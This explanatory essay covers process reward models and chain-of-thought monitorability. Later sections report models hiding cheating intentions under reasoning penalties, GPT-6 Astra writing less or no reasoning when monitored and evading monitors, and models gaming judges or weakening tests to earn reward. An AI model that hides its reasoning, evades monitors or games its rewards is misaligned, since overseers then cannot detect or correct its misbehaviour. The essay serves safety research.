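If r is 0.80, q₁ is 0.75 and q₂ is 0.40, the score is too high by 0.40. Only 0.05 of that is the PRM's own mistake, which more training data might reduce. The other 0.35 comes from the change of model, and would remain even if the PRM had learned its labels perfectly. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems with images, overestimation was worse on a problem set unlike the training data. (A PRM that judges correctness has no second term.)

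A PRM can also be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Suppose that half of a group of steps lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A PRM that gives them all 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the average success rate across the group is 50%.

A single predicted success rate also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. BetaPRM, the method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), predicts a range of plausible success rates, described by a mean and a concentration. At a mean of 0.75, raising the concentration from 4 to 40 reduces the standard deviation from about 0.19 to about 0.07. The PRM learns from the count of successful completions, so it can treat six successes in eight attempts as a rough estimate of the success rate, not as exactly 0.75. In best-of-N tests with one underlying model, this raised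 accuracy by an average of 3.37 points. The PRM's ability to find wrong steps stayed about the same. The concentration is also learned, so it could be misleadingly high on reasoning that the training data lacked.

### Declining to answer

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if a system acts on it. The simplest action is to abstain and pass the problem to a person or a stronger checker. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) describes a verifier of medical reasoning that can return "unknown". It did so mainly when its confidence was low. Its more confident verdicts were more often right, although confidence and accuracy did not match exactly.

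A jury can abstain whenever its members disagree. Liu's four models were unanimous on 85% of the MATH problems and right in 99.5% of those cases. Agreement was a much weaker signal on two other tests, where unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time (GPQA) and 70.2% of the time (MMLU-Pro). Liu's figures imply that the jury agreed on about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions and was wrong on six of them.

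Han and colleagues use disagreement among sampled solutions to decide when to rely on a PRM. If at least half of the solutions share an answer, their rule accepts it. Otherwise, it selects the solution with the best PRM score. This beat both a majority vote and the PRM alone on MATH problems, because the vote was reliable when the right answer was common and the PRM could sometimes select the right answer when it was rare. The rule did not help in two tests where the vote was much worse than the PRM. It also relies on the PRM for the problems on which the policy's answers are most scattered. These are likely to be the hardest problems, so the PRM's training data probably cover them least.

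## Can people supervise reasoning steps they cannot easily check?

People can only partly supervise reasoning steps they cannot easily check. The annotators who labelled olympiad solutions for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training and reference solutions, but they often disagreed about where the first mistake was. This matters because some AI safety researchers want people to judge steps on tasks whose results nobody can check. Rewarding steps may also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing.

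### The safety case for supervising steps

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to build a flood barrier. Nobody will know for decades whether its advice was good, so there is no outcome to train on. But engineers can already judge parts of the work, such as whether the system used the right river records and whether its forecast follows from them. Supporters of process supervision propose dividing long tasks into parts that make sense on their own and training on people's judgements of those parts.

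They also argue that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding outcomes. A measured outcome only approximates what people want, and corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable system than doing the work. For example, a system rewarded for low reported flood damage could learn to influence the reports. If people reward only steps that seem sensible before anyone carries them out, training doesn't reinforce a harmful action just because it improved the measured result.

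Lightman and colleagues made a similar case for mathematics in 2023, arguing that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, which should make a model's reasoning easier to interpret. Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax, but they described their PRM's lead over their ORM as a negative tax. That lead came from choosing among finished solutions, so process supervision may still reduce performance when developers train policies on step scores.

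Supporters of process supervision expect commercial pressure against it. Developers can usually improve any single measure of success by training all the parts of a system together on that measure, but each part then loses its separate meaning. Image recognition and language processing both moved from structured systems to joint training. Developers have their own reason to resist this pressure, because a system trained only on results may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Sceptics reply that a process with thousands of parts may be no easier to understand than a model trained on a clear objective, so people might better spend their limited time defining the outcome well.

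### What a judged step leaves out

Critics of the safety case point out that unsupervised thinking produces each supervised step. In some proposals, a step could be a whole plan that the system writes after hours of work that nobody reads. People judge the plan, but training strengthens whatever helped produce it, including the ability to predict what the judges will like. The system may therefore learn to write plans that look better than they are.

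Some critics accept that learning to impress a judge is less dangerous than learning to acquire money or influence. They also accept that judging steps in advance would stop training from gradually reinforcing the pursuit of money or influence. They worry more that a system could develop long-term goals of its own, write good plans while people are judging it, and act differently when circumstances change. Supporters think this is less likely if training has never rewarded unintended results, especially in a model that learned most of what it knows from human writing.

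Critics also expect a large loss of performance, because a judge usually has less information about the project than the system does. Suppose the flood system proposes asking a dam operator for the records from one week in 1998. An engineer who has not followed the work cannot tell whether this is the most useful request or a waste of time, and she might have to repeat much of the analysis to find out. The value of the request also depends on what information the system already has, and the system may express uncertainty only because judges approve of careful-sounding requests.

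A step may also be good for reasons that no person understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first suspected was a mistake. Training on the commentators' approval would have discouraged that move.

Judges can reduce these costs by thoroughly examining a small sample of steps with help from AI assistants. Developers can also check answers on short tasks and reserve human judgement for long tasks with unclear results. The critics forecast a very large cost partly because they expect the most capable future systems to learn mainly by reinforcement learning and planning. Their forecast may not apply to systems that still rely heavily on human text.

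### Where human labels run out

*ProcessBench* shows how hard it can be to judge reasoning steps, even under good conditions. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on which step contained the first mistake in the finished benchmark's flawed solutions.

| Problem set | Immediate three-way agreement |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% |

The Omni-MATH solutions are longer, which may explain part of the fall. The figures also exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly for disagreement, so agreement across all the solutions the annotators read must have been lower.

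A rough calculation suggests the disagreement was concentrated in certain solutions. If each annotator had the same independent chance of finding the first mistake in every solution, and wrong verdicts never matched, the Omni-MATH figure would imply a chance of about 76%. Five annotators would then fail to produce three matching verdicts only about 10% of the time, but the actual discard rate was about three times as high. Some solutions were probably so difficult or ambiguous that adding annotators helped little.

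Discarding solutions that annotators disagree about would leave a gap in the training data where people find the reasoning hardest. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. If most annotators miss a plausible mistake, they will agree that the step is correct, and the process reward model (PRM) will learn to accept the mistake.

The problem gets worse when the policy is more capable than its judges. On an unsolved research problem, they have no reference solution or known answer to check steps against. People could still label steps in easier problems and hope that a PRM trained on those labels also scores harder problems accurately, as Sun and colleagues tried to do, but they would need another way to check its scores on the harder problems. An AI assistant can point out possible mistakes, and a person may then confirm one that she would not have found herself. But if the assistant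 finds nothing, she cannot tell whether the step is sound or the assistant missed a flaw.

### Approval of actions in MONA

In MONA (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a human overseer judges whether a proposed action seems like a good idea given its likely long-term effects, rather than labelling a reasoning step as right or wrong. The training is "myopic" because the algorithm ignores what actually happens later.

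Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, aₜ:

rₜ + aₜ

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning 1 point if the program passes. Weak tests are easy to pass, so they raise the later reward. The table uses invented numbers to show how much credit the model gets for writing the tests.

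| | Weak tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the program passes | 100% | 60% |
| Credit from the later reward only | **1.0** | 0.6 |
| Credit from the later reward plus approval | **1.5** | 1.4 |
| Credit under MONA | 0.5 | **0.8** |

Adding approval to the ordinary reward isn't enough here, because the model still gets more reward from weak tests. MONA removes the incentive to use weak tests to make later success easier. The overseer must still prefer thorough tests, but doesn't have to work out the whole scheme.

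Much of what researchers call process supervision lacks this protection. Rollout labels make a step's score depend on later results. Even when people label the steps, an algorithm that adds up later step scores gives early steps credit for what follows.

MONA does not require anyone to read the model's thinking between actions. It also does not prevent deception within a single action, since a proposal that fools the overseer still earns approval. As critics of the safety case predicted, training will not reinforce an unusual action that is good for reasons the overseer cannot see, however well it turns out.

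### When written reasoning is also evidence

Developers also read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

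Rewarding the reasoning can interfere with this. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 20% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats. A pass earns 1 point, and a grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Honest work then earns 0.2 on average, open cheating 0.4 and silent cheating 0.9. A penalty above 0.7 would make open cheating score lower than honest work, but silent cheating would still score highest, so the penalty teaches the model to leave out reasoning that would reveal its cheating.

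Baker and colleagues (2025) found that strong training pressure against bad intentions in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide those intentions while still misbehaving.

That finding isn't direct evidence of what happens when a PRM rewards correct algebra. A grader that looks for signs of cheating encourages the model to hide them, whereas a mathematical PRM mainly encourages it to write valid-looking steps. But both reward the text, and neither can confirm that the text describes how the model reached its answer. If a model can solve the problem without writing anything down, it could write the steps afterwards to earn the PRM's reward.

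Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that monitorability may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, covering the evidence that developers should have before they continue a frontier training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the guidelines include the rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation and doesn't show that every OpenAI training run has met it.

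OpenAI has broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders read the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with its analysis. This suggests that reasoning can remain useful as evidence after some exposure to graders, but a PRM that scores every step throughout training would put much more direct pressure on it.

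### Monitorability in 2026

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep that reasoning monitorable. One warning sign is controllability, the model's ability to change its reasoning on request. Researchers can test this by, for example, asking it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A model that can do this may also be able to leave other things out of its reasoning.

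The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports reassuring results from March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most models in an accompanying study stayed below 10%, although they controlled their final outputs much more often.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, did far better on this kind of test, which is bad for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026) gives these figures from OpenAI's system card for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

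| Model | Instructions followed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

(The March figure is for longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so it is not directly comparable.)

OpenAI described the change as a decline in monitorability. When researchers told Astra they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used tools. Its monitorability fell further when they told it to evade the monitor.

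Although Astra behaved worse on some measures, it triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra could have behaved better, but if the warnings depended partly on visible reasoning, the monitor could also have missed more misbehaviour.

Later reports show no recovery. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He adds that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests.

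Rewarding the reasoning is only one possible reason it becomes harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models that predicted text better before any reinforcement learning were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. In the study described by The Decoder, however, reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, so the effect may depend on the model or the type of training. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder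 as models become more capable.

### Whether to reward the reasoning

The case for rewarding steps is strongest where answer checks fail, as they often do on olympiad problems. Long projects such as the flood barrier may have no answer to check. Leaving reasoning unrewarded also doesn't guarantee that people can read it, as DeepSeek found when R1-Zero mixed languages. And if models become harder to monitor as they become more capable anyway, developers who refuse to reward steps may give up better reasoning and still lose the ability to monitor it.

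The argument for leaving reasoning unrewarded is that the model is then not trained to make its reasoning look good, so a monitor can use that reasoning to catch misbehavior even when the model's answers and actions seem acceptable. If reasoning is already becoming harder to monitor, that is another reason not to add pressure by rewarding it. The damage from rewarding it could be hard to notice, because misleading reasoning may look better than the reasoning it replaced. Developers can often train on answer checks instead, and policies have learned to exploit many PRMs, so in those cases developers may lose little performance by leaving reasoning unrewarded.

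Some uses of process supervision avoid most of the conflict. A PRM can choose among finished solutions without changing the policy, although the pressure returns if developers later train the policy on the chosen solutions. Developers can also leave the model's private reasoning ungraded and reward only the steps in the solution or proof it submits. But the same model writes both, so habits learned in one may spread to the other. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with and without rewards on the submitted steps, then comparing how often a monitor catches deliberate misbehaviour in each copy's private reasoning.

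Better monitoring would weaken the case against rewarding steps. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on capability limits they will not cross until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. If such a successor worked, developers could reward written steps without losing their main way of detecting misbehaviour. They would have to avoid training models against the new monitor, or it could develop the same weakness.
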